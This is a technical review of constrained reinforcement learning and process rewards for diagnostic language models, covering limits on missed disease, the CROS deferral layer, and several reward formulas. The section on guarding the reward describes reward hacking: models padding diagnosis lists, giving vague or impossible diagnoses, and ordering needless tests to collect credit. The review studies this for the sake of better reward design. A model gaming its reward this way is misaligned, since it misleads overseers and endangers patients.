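| Policy | Missed per 1,000 patients | Resource cost per patient | Within a limit of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 100 | 0 | No |
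| Test a random 78% and discharge the rest | 30 | 1.48 | Yes |
| Test everyone | 10 | 1.90 | Yes |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 4.50 | Yes |

The policy that stays within the limit with the least resource use is to test 78% of patients, chosen at random. No penalty for a missed case makes this the single best policy. When the penalty rises past about 21.1 units, the best policy changes from discharging everyone to testing everyone. At the threshold itself, those two policies and every mixture of them are equally good, so testing 78% of patients is no better than testing 20%.

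The multiplier update handles this by alternating between two policies. Suppose training starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 100. Discharging everyone misses disease in a fraction of patients 0.07 above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 7 each round. When it reaches 28, the program switches to testing everyone. The missed fraction is then 0.02 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 2 each round until discharging everyone scores better again. From then on, the multiplier moves up and down around 21.1, and in every nine rounds the program tests everyone in seven and discharges everyone in two.

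The average over the rounds is correct, since seven ninths is 78%, but the policy from any single round misses either 100 patients or 10. If the designer stops training and installs the latest policy, it could miss more than three times as many patients as the limit allows. A neural network that assigns a probability to each action can in principle learn the mixture, but the designer has to check that it has.

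*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses the reverse problem, in which spending on tests is limited and the aim is to learn as much as possible about the diagnosis. Bingham distinguishes a hard budget, which no patient's work-up may exceed, from a budget that holds only on average. With an average budget, some price on testing always gives the same best value as the limit, provided that the policy may randomise. With a hard budget and no randomising, the best value can be lower, and Bingham calls the difference the randomisation gap. If the program picks its tests in advance, the gap is at most the difference in value between the nearest frontier policies on either side of the budget, and it disappears when one of them spends exactly the budget.

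In the worked example, ruling out randomisation means testing everyone, which costs 0.42 units more per patient than the mixture. A real work-up with many possible tests offers more policies, so neighbouring policies are usually closer together and ruling out randomisation adds less cost.

The program that Bingham studies selects tests greedily, but it scores each test by its expected information minus $\lambda$ times its price, instead of dividing by the price, and it stops when no score is positive. Bingham proves that the program falls short of the best hard-budget policy by at most the loss from planning only one step at a time plus $\lambda$ times the unspent budget. The planning loss was close to zero in about 4,000 small artificial problems that a computer could solve exactly. Nobody could compute it in a test on 202,971 hospital admissions, so the theory gives no guarantee at the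 scale a hospital would need.

Like other greedy programs, this one can overlook tests that are useful only together, and it may stop before ordering anything. A spending limit does not prevent this, because ordering no tests always satisfies it. A limit on the share of sick patients missed does rule out sending everyone home untested. But treating everyone satisfies that limit, so the designer still has to account for false alarms.

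### Deciding by lot who gets tested

When a policy tests a random 78% of patients, two people with the same symptoms and the same results can get different care by chance. Of every 1,000 patients in the example, 222 go home untested, including about 22 who are sick. The policy misses all 22 of them, but only about 8 of the 78 sick patients it tests. The hospital stays within its limit, but this would be hard to explain to the sick patients it didn't test.

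The reasons for using lotteries elsewhere in health care don't apply well to the hospital in the example. When there isn't enough of something for everyone who has an equal claim to it, drawing lots at least avoids favouritism. Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to allocate places in its public insurance programme. Clinical trials can justify assigning patients at random because nobody knows which treatment is better. The hospital in the example has enough tests for everyone and knows that testing finds disease. It leaves some patients untested only because it has decided that 30 missed cases are acceptable.

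Someone who prefers to set a penalty for missed disease would add that the lottery suits only a hospital that values a missed case at exactly 21.1 units. Any other hospital should test everyone if it thinks a missed case is worse than that, and nobody if it thinks it is less bad.

Hospitals can usually avoid most of the randomness by using what they know about each patient. Suppose that half the patients have a 15% chance of disease and the other half a 5% chance. Testing the whole higher-risk half and one in nine of the others misses 30 cases per 1,000 patients, and requires tests for only 56% of patients instead of 78%. With a finer measure of risk, the hospital would choose at random only among patients right at the cut-off, or could test all of them for a small extra cost.

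A limit on missed disease also implies a penalty for each missed case, even if nobody chose one. In the example, this penalty (the multiplier) settles around 21.1, which is the number of units the hospital uses to find each extra case. If a clinic where only 5% of patients are sick adopts the same limit of missing 30% of them, its tests find fewer cases, so it uses about 43 units for each extra one. A common penalty would find more disease overall with the same resources, but a common limit gives sick patients the same chance of detection at both sites. Under a common penalty of 30 units, the clinic would stop testing altogether.

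### Constrained training on general-practice cases

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, tried constrained training on a language model that plays a general practitioner. Their benchmark contains 2,428 cases from real visits, which two senior physicians checked. The model can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Referral, a form of deferral, is the correct decision in 201 of the 485 test cases. A general practitioner can safely manage the other 284.

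The model was trained with limits of 0 on the average safety cost and $100 on the average cost of tests per consultation. The safety cost is 1 if the model makes the wrong choice between treating and referring, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which a language model attempts each case several times and learns from the attempts that score better than the group's average. The constrained version scores the reward and each cost separately against the group, then combines them:

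$$A = Z_{\text{reward}} - \lambda_{\text{safety}}\,Z_{\text{safety}} - \lambda_{\text{tests}}\,Z_{\text{tests}}$$

Each $Z$ is the number of standard deviations an attempt is above or below the group's average. Training makes attempts with a high $A$ more likely. After each update, the multipliers change according to how far the average costs are from their limits. For comparison, the researchers trained the model with plain GRPO, which combines everything into one fixed reward.

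| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Needless referrals | Test cost per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
| Plain GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

Constrained training did better than plain GRPO on every measure in the table, but it far exceeded both limits. The model chose wrongly between treating and referring in 49% of cases, against a limit of 0, and spent more than four times the $100 allowance. It missed about three fewer referrals than plain GRPO among 201 patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

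Because the limit is 0 and the safety cost can never fall below it, the multiplier can rise but never come down. Chen and colleagues found that a large multiplier would make training unstable, so they capped it at 6. The multiplier probably reached the cap, given how often the model was wrong. From then on, the constraint would have become a fixed penalty of 6, which the model could trade against other rewards. The researchers state that their method does not formally guarantee safety, and they report the failure rates for that reason.

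GRPO compares each attempt at a case with the group's average, which may also have weakened the constraint. If every attempt makes the same mistake, none is worse than average, so the safety cost for that case has no effect on training, however high the multiplier. The untrained model missed 89.6% of the referrals it should have made. At that rate, all eight attempts at a case needing referral would miss it about 42% of the time if every case were equally difficult, and more often if difficulty varied.

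A more basic problem is that the model could not identify the patients who needed a specialist. After constrained training, it referred at most 18% of the patients who needed referral and 26% of those who did not. A program that referred 18% of patients at random would have missed about as many referrals and made fewer needless ones. A multiplier can change how many patients a model refers, but it cannot help much if the model can't identify the right ones. Much larger models did only somewhat better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 51.2% of the needed referrals and referred 38.4% of the patients who could have stayed with their general practitioner. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since the researchers acknowledge that these labels reflect one institution's referral habits.

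The safety cost also treats needless and missed referrals as equally bad, although a needless referral wastes a specialist's time and a missed one can leave a cancer untreated. A model could lower its average safety cost by making ten fewer needless referrals while missing nine more necessary ones. Separate limits for the two errors would prevent this. The limit on missed referrals would have to be above 0, because a model could only meet a limit of 0 by referring everyone.

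### Stopping, continuing or deferring

In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) leave the diagnostic model unchanged and add a separate layer called CROS. After each result, the model gives its current diagnosis and proposes another test. CROS then accepts the diagnosis, allows the test or defers the patient to a clinician. It cannot choose a different test.

A second program estimates the chance that the current diagnosis is wrong. CROS accepts the diagnosis as soon as this estimate falls below a threshold, and defers if that has not happened after a set number of tests. Each combination of threshold and number of tests is one policy.

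The researchers required the policy to diagnose at least 70% of patients automatically, a share called its coverage, and allowed at most 25% of those diagnoses to be wrong. Without the coverage requirement, a program could meet the error limit by deferring almost everyone, just as a program can avoid missing disease by treating everyone.

The policy then has to pass a statistical check on patients who played no part in choosing it. Suppose it makes $K$ automatic diagnoses among $n$ patients, and $E$ of them are wrong. The check calculates two probabilities:

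$$p_{\text{error}} = P[\text{Bin}(K,\, 0.25) \le E], \qquad p_{\text{coverage}} = P[\text{Bin}(n,\, 0.70) \ge K]$$

$\text{Bin}(K, 0.25)$ is the number of errors in $K$ diagnoses if each has a 25% chance of being wrong. The first probability is therefore the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 25%, and the second is the chance of such high coverage if the true coverage were only 70%. The policy passes if both are at most 5%. In one check on 367 patients, CROS diagnosed 280 automatically and got 51 wrong. A policy at the limits would average about 70 errors in 280 diagnoses and 257 automatic diagnoses in 367 patients. Both probabilities were about 0.4%, so the policy passed.

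These are exact binomial tests, and they remain valid even if the estimates of error are poor. If the researchers fix the policy before seeing the results for the patients in the check, and future patients come from the same population, the chance of approving a policy that breaks either limit is at most 5%. Constrained GRPO gives no such guarantee, because it uses the limits only during training.

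Wu and Rus tested CROS on the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. Their main version picks one of three policies at random for each patient. With two limits, the lowest-cost mixture never needs more than three policies, just as the worked example needed two for one limit. The table compares the main version with other ways of using the same diagnostic model on 367 test patients. Costs are in relative units, with a blood count at 1, a deferral at 10 and a CT scan at 12.

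| Stopping rule | Diagnosed automatically | Wrong among those | Wrong automatic diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rule | 100% | 30.8% | 308 | 8.14 |
| The model's own rule, with deferral when unsure | 77.4% | 23.2% | 180 | 10.40 |
| CROS, random mixture | 78.8% | 16.9% | 133 | 5.57 |
| CROS, single policy | 80.9% | 17.5% | 142 | 6.47 |
| Cheapest policy, chosen without the limits | 85.0% | 20.2% | 172 | 1.50 |

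In the main comparison, CROS has an error rate of 16.9% and the model's own rule has one of 30.8%, but these rates describe different patients. The model's own rule diagnoses everyone, while CROS refers about a fifth of patients, those whose diagnosis looks most doubtful, to a clinician. Leaving out the hardest patients would lower the error rate even if the diagnoses were no better. When the model's own rule can also defer, its error rate falls to 23.2% at similar coverage, so deferral alone accounts for more than half of the difference. The remaining gap of about six points is better evidence for CROS.

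Counting wrong automatic diagnoses among all patients keeps deferrals from shrinking the denominator, but it still leaves out mistakes by the clinicians who take over. If they misdiagnosed 30% of the patients whom CROS deferred, total wrong diagnoses would rise from 133 to about 197 per 1,000 patients. The cost assigned to each deferral, 10 units, is also a guess. If it were more than about 22 units, the model's own rule would have a lower cost than CROS. In a busy department, the cost would probably grow with each deferral, as it did for expert screening in the heart-sound competition.

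Little of the improvement comes from better testing. The model was wrong about 28.3% of patients before any tests, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all twelve. At most stages, more than 60% of the tests it requested had no result in the records, so requests often added cost but no information. The lowest-cost policy in the table ordered no tests. It diagnosed patients from their history and first measurements and deferred the doubtful ones, but it failed the statistical check.

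Comparing the single CROS policy with the mixture gives a rough estimate of the benefit of randomisation. The single policy cost 0.9 units more per patient, slightly less than the price of a blood count, and the difference in error rates was too small to be conclusive. A hospital that objected to deciding care at random could use the single policy here at little extra cost.

The mixture was also less reliable. Wu and Rus redivided their development patients 20 times and designed the policies again each time. The single policy passed the check in 15 attempts, but the mixture passed in only 6. In 5 attempts, no mixture met the stricter design-stage limits of 20% for errors and 80% for coverage.

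A likely reason is that minimising cost favours policies that only just meet their limits. The researchers chose each mixture using only 165 patients, so its measured error rate could easily be 3 or 4 percentage points too low. A policy that barely meets a limit in such a small sample will often break it in the next. Any method that minimises cost under a limit has this weakness, and a wider safety margin reduces it but requires more tests or more deferrals.

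While developing earlier versions of the method, the researchers had also seen the correct diagnoses of the patients used in both the check and the final test. They therefore describe the results as exploratory and do not claim the guarantee. To claim it, they would need to stop changing the policy and then run the check once on new patients.

### Why an overall limit can hide dangerous misses

Even a valid guarantee from CROS would cover only the overall error rate, which counts every wrong diagnosis equally. In one random run of the mixture on the 367 test patients, the results varied widely between diseases.

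| Correct diagnosis | Automatic diagnoses | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 85 | 3 |
| Bowel obstruction | 42 | 2 |
| Pancreatitis | 27 | 9 |
| Diverticulitis | 18 | 9 |
| Nonspecific abdominal pain | 10 | 10 |
| The other four diagnoses | 106 | 14 |

The overall error rate in this run was 16.3%, but among the patients whom CROS diagnosed automatically, it accepted a wrong diagnosis for a third of those with pancreatitis and half of those with diverticulitis. Even if all 27 of its automatic diagnoses in patients with pancreatitis had been wrong, the overall rate would have been 22.6%, still within the 25% limit. Good results for appendicitis, the most common diagnosis, offset the errors in other diagnoses when the overall rate is calculated.

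The errors also differ in kind. CROS gave a specific disease as the diagnosis for all ten patients with nonspecific pain whom it diagnosed automatically, which is a false alarm. Mistaking pancreatitis for gastroenteritis could send a seriously ill patient home, while mistaking it for a bowel obstruction would probably keep the patient in hospital, where doctors could still find the right diagnosis. A limit on dangerous misses would have to count the patients who are treated too late because of the error, but this study's records do not identify them.

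Setting a separate limit for each dangerous disease would help, but showing that a system meets it takes many patients. To show that a system misses at most one heart attack in 200, with the same 5% chance of a wrong approval, a hospital would need 598 patients with heart attacks and no misses among them. In the British troponin cohort, 3.6% of patients had a heart attack. At that rate, the hospital would have to test the system on about 16,600 people with suspected heart attacks, even if the system deferred none of them. With one miss, it would need about 950 patients with heart attacks.

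## Rewarding how evidence is gathered

Penalties and limits on missed disease both depend only on how a work-up ends. Murphy and Saenz argue that this can teach language models to take shortcuts. A model that gains points for the right decision and loses a few for each question can often raise its average score most easily by asking fewer questions and assuming that the patient has a common condition. That assumption is right for most patients but wrong for the few who most need a careful work-up. They propose a process reward, which gives credit for useful steps as well as for the final answer.

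### Why one score per case is a weak signal

Most of this work uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same case. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train models on mathematics. If attempt $i$ ends with the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\text{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

Training then makes the whole attempt more or less likely, so every question in it has the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

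The table shows four invented attempts to handle one emergency patient. The values come from a case in Murphy and Saenz's study, where emergency treatment is worth 0.95, admission to hospital is worth 0.20, and each question subtracts 0.03.

| Attempt | Final reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four useful questions, then emergency treatment | 0.83 | +0.53 |
| The same four and two pointless ones, then emergency treatment | 0.77 | +0.33 |
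| One question, then emergency treatment on a hunch | 0.92 | +0.84 |
| One question, then admission | 0.17 | −1.70 |

The two pointless questions become more likely because they happened to precede the right decision, and the hunch gets the largest boost. Over many cases, these errors partly cancel out, since the same hunch will be wrong for other patients. But the penalty for asking a question applies in every case, while the benefit appears only if the answer matters for that patient and the model acts on it. A model that cannot yet use the answers well is therefore likely to learn to stop asking.

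### Three simulated clinics

Murphy and Saenz looked for this effect in MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google, using three simulated tasks they wrote. In the diagnostic task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the model can ask about 18 findings before choosing one of five actions, which range from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the second task, the model decides whether to renew a prescription. In the third, it sets the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Every finding is either present or absent, and the simulator always answers correctly.

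Because the researchers know every probability in the simulator, they can calculate the best possible policy, which they call an oracle. In the diagnostic task, the oracle asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more reward per case than the best single action applied to everyone. Asking questions therefore raises the reward that the model is trained to maximize. If the trained model asks too few, the penalties for asking cannot be the only cause, because training failed to find a better policy that exists under the same penalties.

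They compared three kinds of training. The first uses only the value $U$ of the final action, minus 0.03 for each of the $n$ questions. The second adds credit for information:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(H_{t-1} - H_t\big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the patient's risk level after $t$ answers, and $\lambda$ is the value assigned to a unit of information. The third kind separates exploration from the decision. In the exploration phase, the model can only ask questions, and training rewards it for findings that reveal the patient's condition. It can then only choose an action based on those findings. Murphy and Saenz tested every model on the first reward, without the extra credit.

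The second method in effect rewards whole attempts, although they present it as giving credit to individual questions. In the sum, every entropy except the first and last cancels out, leaving $H_0 - H_n$, the total fall in uncertainty. GRPO then compares these totals between attempts. Attempts that yield more information about the patient now score higher, but a pointless question still has the same advantage as the useful ones in the same attempt.

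The table shows results for 60 new patients in the diagnostic task. An attempt counts as near-best if its reward is within 0.03 of the oracle's. The fourth column gives the share of moderate-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts was near-best. The figures for outcome-only training and information credit are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Average reward | Reward for high-risk patients | Near-best for moderate risk | Questions |
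|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Information credit ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separated exploration, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separated exploration, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer than half as many questions as the oracle and did worse on high-risk patients. For one such patient with abdominal pain, it most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The oracle asked four questions and chose emergency treatment, for 0.83.

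Training with information credit did better than training on outcomes alone on every measure, and the most reliable improvement is for the 35 moderate-risk patients. The high-risk figures are much weaker evidence because the test set has only two high-risk patients. The untrained model produced a near-best attempt for one of them. All three models trained with information credit kept that ability, but one of the three trained on outcomes alone lost it. The difference in average reward is also small, and results from individual runs overlap.

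At step 40, separated exploration produced near-best attempts for both high-risk patients but too many questions for low-risk patients. The number of low-risk patients with a near-best attempt fell from 11 of 23 before training to one. This drop overstates the harm, because two unnecessary questions are enough to stop an attempt from counting as near-best but carry a penalty of only 0.06, compared with 0.75 for admitting the emergency patient instead of treating him. The advantage for high-risk patients had disappeared by step 60, and the researchers chose step 40 by looking at the test results, which makes the method look better than it would on new patients.

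Emergencies are rare, which helps explain why outcome-only training neglects them. If one patient in 30 is an emergency, admitting all the emergency patients instead of treating them lowers the average reward per patient by 0.025, while asking every patient one more question lowers it by 0.03. A larger penalty for missed emergencies would strengthen the signal without a process reward, but Murphy and Saenz did not compare the two remedies.

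Information credit can even discourage the right question. If the chance of an emergency is 3% and an alarming answer raises it to 30%, the doctor becomes less certain. Entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.61, so the credit for the question is about −0.095, a penalty three times the question's cost. A question never increases uncertainty when averaged over all possible answers, but GRPO compares attempts at the same patient, whose answers are fixed. An attempt that avoids the alarming question can therefore score higher than one that asks it, unless the model goes on to confirm the emergency and treat it. This may be one reason models trained with information credit asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions, fewer than they asked patients overall.

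### Setting the price of information

In the dosing task, whether asking a useful question increases the total reward depends on $\lambda$. Such a question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 units and carries a penalty of 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the reward for reducing uncertainty is about 0.01, a third of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward is slightly larger than the penalty, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it is more than twice as large, so asking increases the total reward even if no answer could change the dose.

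| Training | Questions per patient | Asked only one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| Outcome only | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best-calibrated setting because the model then asks about as many questions on average as the oracle, which asks 2.77. That average is misleading because the model seems to have switched between asking almost nothing and asking almost everything. If 62% of the attempts contained one question, the others must have averaged at least 5.4, in a task with only six findings to ask about. The model's average reward was also lower than before training. Each row comes from a single training run, and there was little to gain because the oracle earns only 0.075 more than the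 best fixed dose.

### Gaps left by earlier training

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. In the prescription task, this raised the reward for the seven high-risk patients from 0.151 to 0.195, and the model asked 2.8 questions per patient. Outcome-only GRPO then raised the average reward for all patients from 0.318 to 0.431, mostly by cutting the questions to 1.3 per patient. But the reward for high-risk patients fell to 0.032, or to 0.043 with information credit, both well below the untrained model's 0.151. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this decline.

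Murphy and Saenz also tested whether GRPO can repair a gap in the examples. They removed 70% of the high-risk cases from the diagnostic conversations, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on 200 patients. The model did well on average, with a reward of 0.337, but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients. Still, for each of those 14, at least one of its 12 attempts was near-best. GRPO depends on such successes because it can only reinforce what the model already does at least sometimes. When they removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no such choices to reinforce.

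GRPO with information credit raised the reward for high-risk patients to 0.092, but only two of the 14 still had a near-best attempt. Separated exploration raised the reward to 0.040, and five of the 14 still had a near-best attempt. Both methods improved results for the typical high-risk patient, but only from very bad to mediocre. Neither made the model do the careful work-up consistently, and both lowered the average reward over all patients. Putting the missing cases back into the examples would probably work better, provided that the developer knows what is missing.

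All of these patients are synthetic. The researchers chose the value of each action, clinicians did not validate these values, and the experiments used one small model. The experiments are good evidence that average reward can rise while care for rare patients gets worse, but they can't show how often this happens with real patients or larger models.

### Credit for ordering the right tests

In a simulator, researchers can calculate how much each answer reveals. With real medical records they usually can't, so they need another way to recognise a useful test. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a system called DiagAgent with a weighted sum of three rewards:

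$$R = w_1 \times \text{diagnosis} + w_2 \times \text{examinations} + w_3 \times \text{brevity}$$

The diagnosis term rewards accuracy, and the brevity term rewards using fewer turns. The examinations term rewards relevant examinations, judged largely by their overlap with those doctors ordered for the patient. None of the three terms adds a penalty for missing a dangerous disease.

DiagAgent trained inside DiagGym, a second language model that learned from hospital records to generate plausible test results. The simulation is necessary because a record contains no result for a test that nobody ordered. On simulated patients from the hospital database used in training, DiagAgent's diagnostic accuracy was 11.2% higher than the next-best model's. Its lead was smaller on cases from three other sources, where it scored 63.8% and Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored 60.1%. Doctors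 wrote criteria for scoring the work-ups in 399 cases, and on the outside cases DiagAgent scored 50.3 on these criteria, compared with 39.1 for Claude. These scores are better evidence of a good work-up than overlap with past orders, because the doctors specified which steps mattered.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, tried to reward tests for what they contribute to the diagnosis. Their cases come from published case reports, each with a list $M$ of documented tests. The model names its leading diagnosis after every test, and the researchers measure how far this is from the correct one on a medical knowledge graph, a network that links related diseases, by counting the steps between them. If $A$ is the set of tests ordered and $\tilde{A}$ is the set of those after which the leading diagnosis did not move further from the truth, the reward for testing is

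$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{|\tilde{A} \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{diag}} + \min(R_{\text{test}},\, 0.4) - 0.02\,P_{\text{rep}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{diag}}$ is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, $P_{\text{rep}}$ penalizes repeated tests, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards answers in the required format. With the ceiling of 0.4, perfect test ordering with a wrong diagnosis never earns more than a correct diagnosis with no tests. Missing a dangerous disease loses the same 1 point as any other wrong diagnosis.

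Suppose the case report documents eight tests, and the model orders four of them plus one that is not in the report. After one of the four, its leading diagnosis moves further from the truth, so only the other three earn credit. The two lists contain nine distinct tests, so the reward is 3/9, or 0.33. Without the undocumented test, it would have been 3/8, or 0.375. Hsu and colleagues point out that an undocumented test carries no explicit penalty, but it still lowers the score by enlarging the denominator, even if the test was sensible and the case report left it out.

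Their experiments are the most direct evidence here that a process reward can improve diagnosis. They trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with three versions of the reward.

| Reward for testing | Accuracy on MedR-Bench | Accuracy on 300 rare-disease cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% |
| Overlap with documented tests | 75% | 73% |
| Only tests that did not worsen the diagnosis | 77% | 73% |

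Adding some reward for testing helped by 6 to 9 percentage points. The more elaborate version was hardly better than plain overlap, and the two-point difference on the first set of cases is about the size of the variation between repeated evaluations. The elaborate version reduced the share of tests after which the model's diagnosis got worse from 15.2% to 4.6%. But the share after which it improved stayed at about 35%, while the share after which it didn't change rose from about 50% to 60%. A model loses no credit for keeping the same leading diagnosis, so training may have taught it to change its diagnosis less often rather than to interpret results better.

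In a separate comparison on 100 of the rare-disease cases, the trained model ordered tests costing about $1,011 per case and was right in 70% of cases, while the untrained model ordered tests costing $841 and was right in 46%. The reward does not depend on test prices, so the training did not aim for this moderate increase in cost. The reinforcement-learning experiments were added later to a peer-reviewed paper and have not themselves been peer reviewed.

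### Guarding the reward against tricks

Hsu and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for tests and diagnoses that resembled the correct ones. The model soon learned to order similar-sounding tests that did not help, or to name a wrong disease in the right organ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar exploits and added a penalty for them.

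Their model works on pathology cases, in which a specialist examines tissue under a microscope. It first lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further examinations, then gives a final diagnosis once results arrive. If its answer is in the right format, the reward is

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-j/\tau}} + R_e - 0.3\,h$$

Here $i$ is the position of the correct diagnosis on a list of $k$, and the first term is 0 if that diagnosis is absent. The setting $\tau$ controls how much a long list reduces the reward. It is 0.8 before the extra results arrive, when a correct first choice earns about 0.71 whether the list has five entries or ten. Afterwards it is 1.5, and a correct first choice earns 1 if it is the only entry but 0.50 if the list has five. The bonus $R_e$ is 0.1 if another language model judges that the requested examinations can distinguish between the listed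 diseases.

If the judge detects reward hacking, $h$ is 1 and the answer gets no credit for the diagnosis either. The researchers had seen their model add the same rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and give descriptions so vague that they fitted many diseases. The judge therefore looks for diagnoses that contradict the facts, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer. It also compares each answer with the correct disease's known look-alikes, and treats the answer as too vague if it fits most of them.

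This reward penalizes some harmless mistakes more than dangerous ones. Missing a melanoma and missing a benign mole both earn 0 for the diagnosis, while an impossible entry on the list lowers the reward by 0.3 and each formatting error lowers it by 0.5. These penalties are reasonable for guiding training, but a clinician would not rank the errors this way.

On 386 test cases, the 7-billion-parameter model included the correct disease in its first list 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate examples. Its final diagnosis was correct in 38.2% of cases, compared with 30.1% for the imitation-only model. Several larger models were better at the final diagnosis, including one with 32 billion parameters that reached 48.9% with imitation training alone.

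The penalty did not prevent every exploit of the reward. In one published example, a woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the blood-vessel lining. The trained model's first list of possible diagnoses was mostly "metastatic" tumours, including metastatic lipoma, although lipomas are benign and do not spread. In another, the model requested at least 21 stains and molecular tests for a man with a history of liver cancer, although his tumour contained bile, which pointed strongly to the same cancer. The reward does not penalise the number of examinations requested, so a long request earns the bonus as easily as a short one.

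### Making credit depend on evidence

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, were concerned that a model can name the right disease without seeing the evidence for it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on published cases of rare disease, in which it can question and examine the patient, order tests, consult specialists and search the literature. For a case with images, the reward for a diagnosis is

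$$R = d\,\big(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the credit for correctness, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the share of the image records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns only 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. MedAction adds its reward for testing to the reward for the diagnosis, so a wrong answer can still earn something for good tests. The formula here multiplies the two, so gathering evidence earns nothing if the diagnosis is wrong. A missed dangerous disease therefore earns no diagnostic credit, the same as any other complete miss. The model can also defer to a human, which has a separate reward.

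The training also addresses the problem of equal credit for every question more directly than information credit does. The model attempts each case nine times. The program groups points where different attempts had reached a similar stage of the work-up, then compares what the model did next. If the model has the same evidence in two attempts but orders the decisive scan in only one, that choice can get its own credit. The comparison works only when several attempts reach similar stages, which is less likely in long work-ups.

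The trained model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 percentage points more than after imitation alone. In 32.5% of cases, it was correct and had obtained at least half of the available test evidence, compared with 25.7% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Doctors reviewed 200 work-ups that had ended in a diagnosis scored as correct, and rated 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. These ratings give little information about work-ups that ended in a wrong diagnosis.

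LA-CDM, a 2025 system from the Technical University of Munich, uses two language-model agents. One proposes a diagnosis and states how confident it is, and the other decides whether to order another test. Training rewards the first agent for confidence that matches how often it is right, which gives the second a sounder basis for stopping. The researchers reported better diagnoses and more efficient testing on records of patients with abdominal pain. Well-calibrated confidence is useful for any stopping rule, but like a measure of uncertainty, it doesn't account for harm.

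The table compares the five reward formulas.

| Source | What earns credit in the work-up | What limits testing | Charge for missing a dangerous disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Saenz | Reducing uncertainty | 0.03 per question | Depends on the value set for each action |
| Qiu and colleagues | Relevant examinations | A reward for fewer turns | No separate charge |
| Hsu and colleagues | Documented tests that do not worsen the diagnosis | A small penalty for repeats | The same as for any wrong diagnosis |
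| Hua and colleagues | Tests that can separate the listed diseases | Nothing | The same as for any wrong diagnosis |
| Zhan and colleagues | Reading image reports before a correct diagnosis | A limit on the number of interactions | The same as for any wrong diagnosis |

Of the five rewards, only Murphy and Saenz's can penalize a missed emergency more than a missed minor illness, and it is also the only one not based on real patients. The other four depend mainly on whether the diagnosis is right, so they may improve accuracy without improving safety.

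### The risk of rewarding needless tests

A process reward is itself a proxy for good care. Suppose that doctors ordered ten tests for a patient and only four of them affected the diagnosis. A model that orders just those four has an overlap of 0.4 with the record, while one that copies all ten has an overlap of 1. A penalty for each turn discourages the extra tests, but the designer must then again decide how much weight to give to avoiding tests, and the result depends on that choice.

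Rewarding overlap with the tests doctors ordered can also teach a model to repeat their omissions. If a doctor missed a heart attack because she never measured troponin, the model is rewarded for leaving the test out too, and the record may list the wrong diagnosis as correct. Case reports tend to include unusual findings and omit routine ones. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists contain redundant tests and lack many reasonable ones. Judging a test by its effect on the model's diagnosis helps with the redundant tests, but the model still gets no reward for a reasonable test that is missing from the list.

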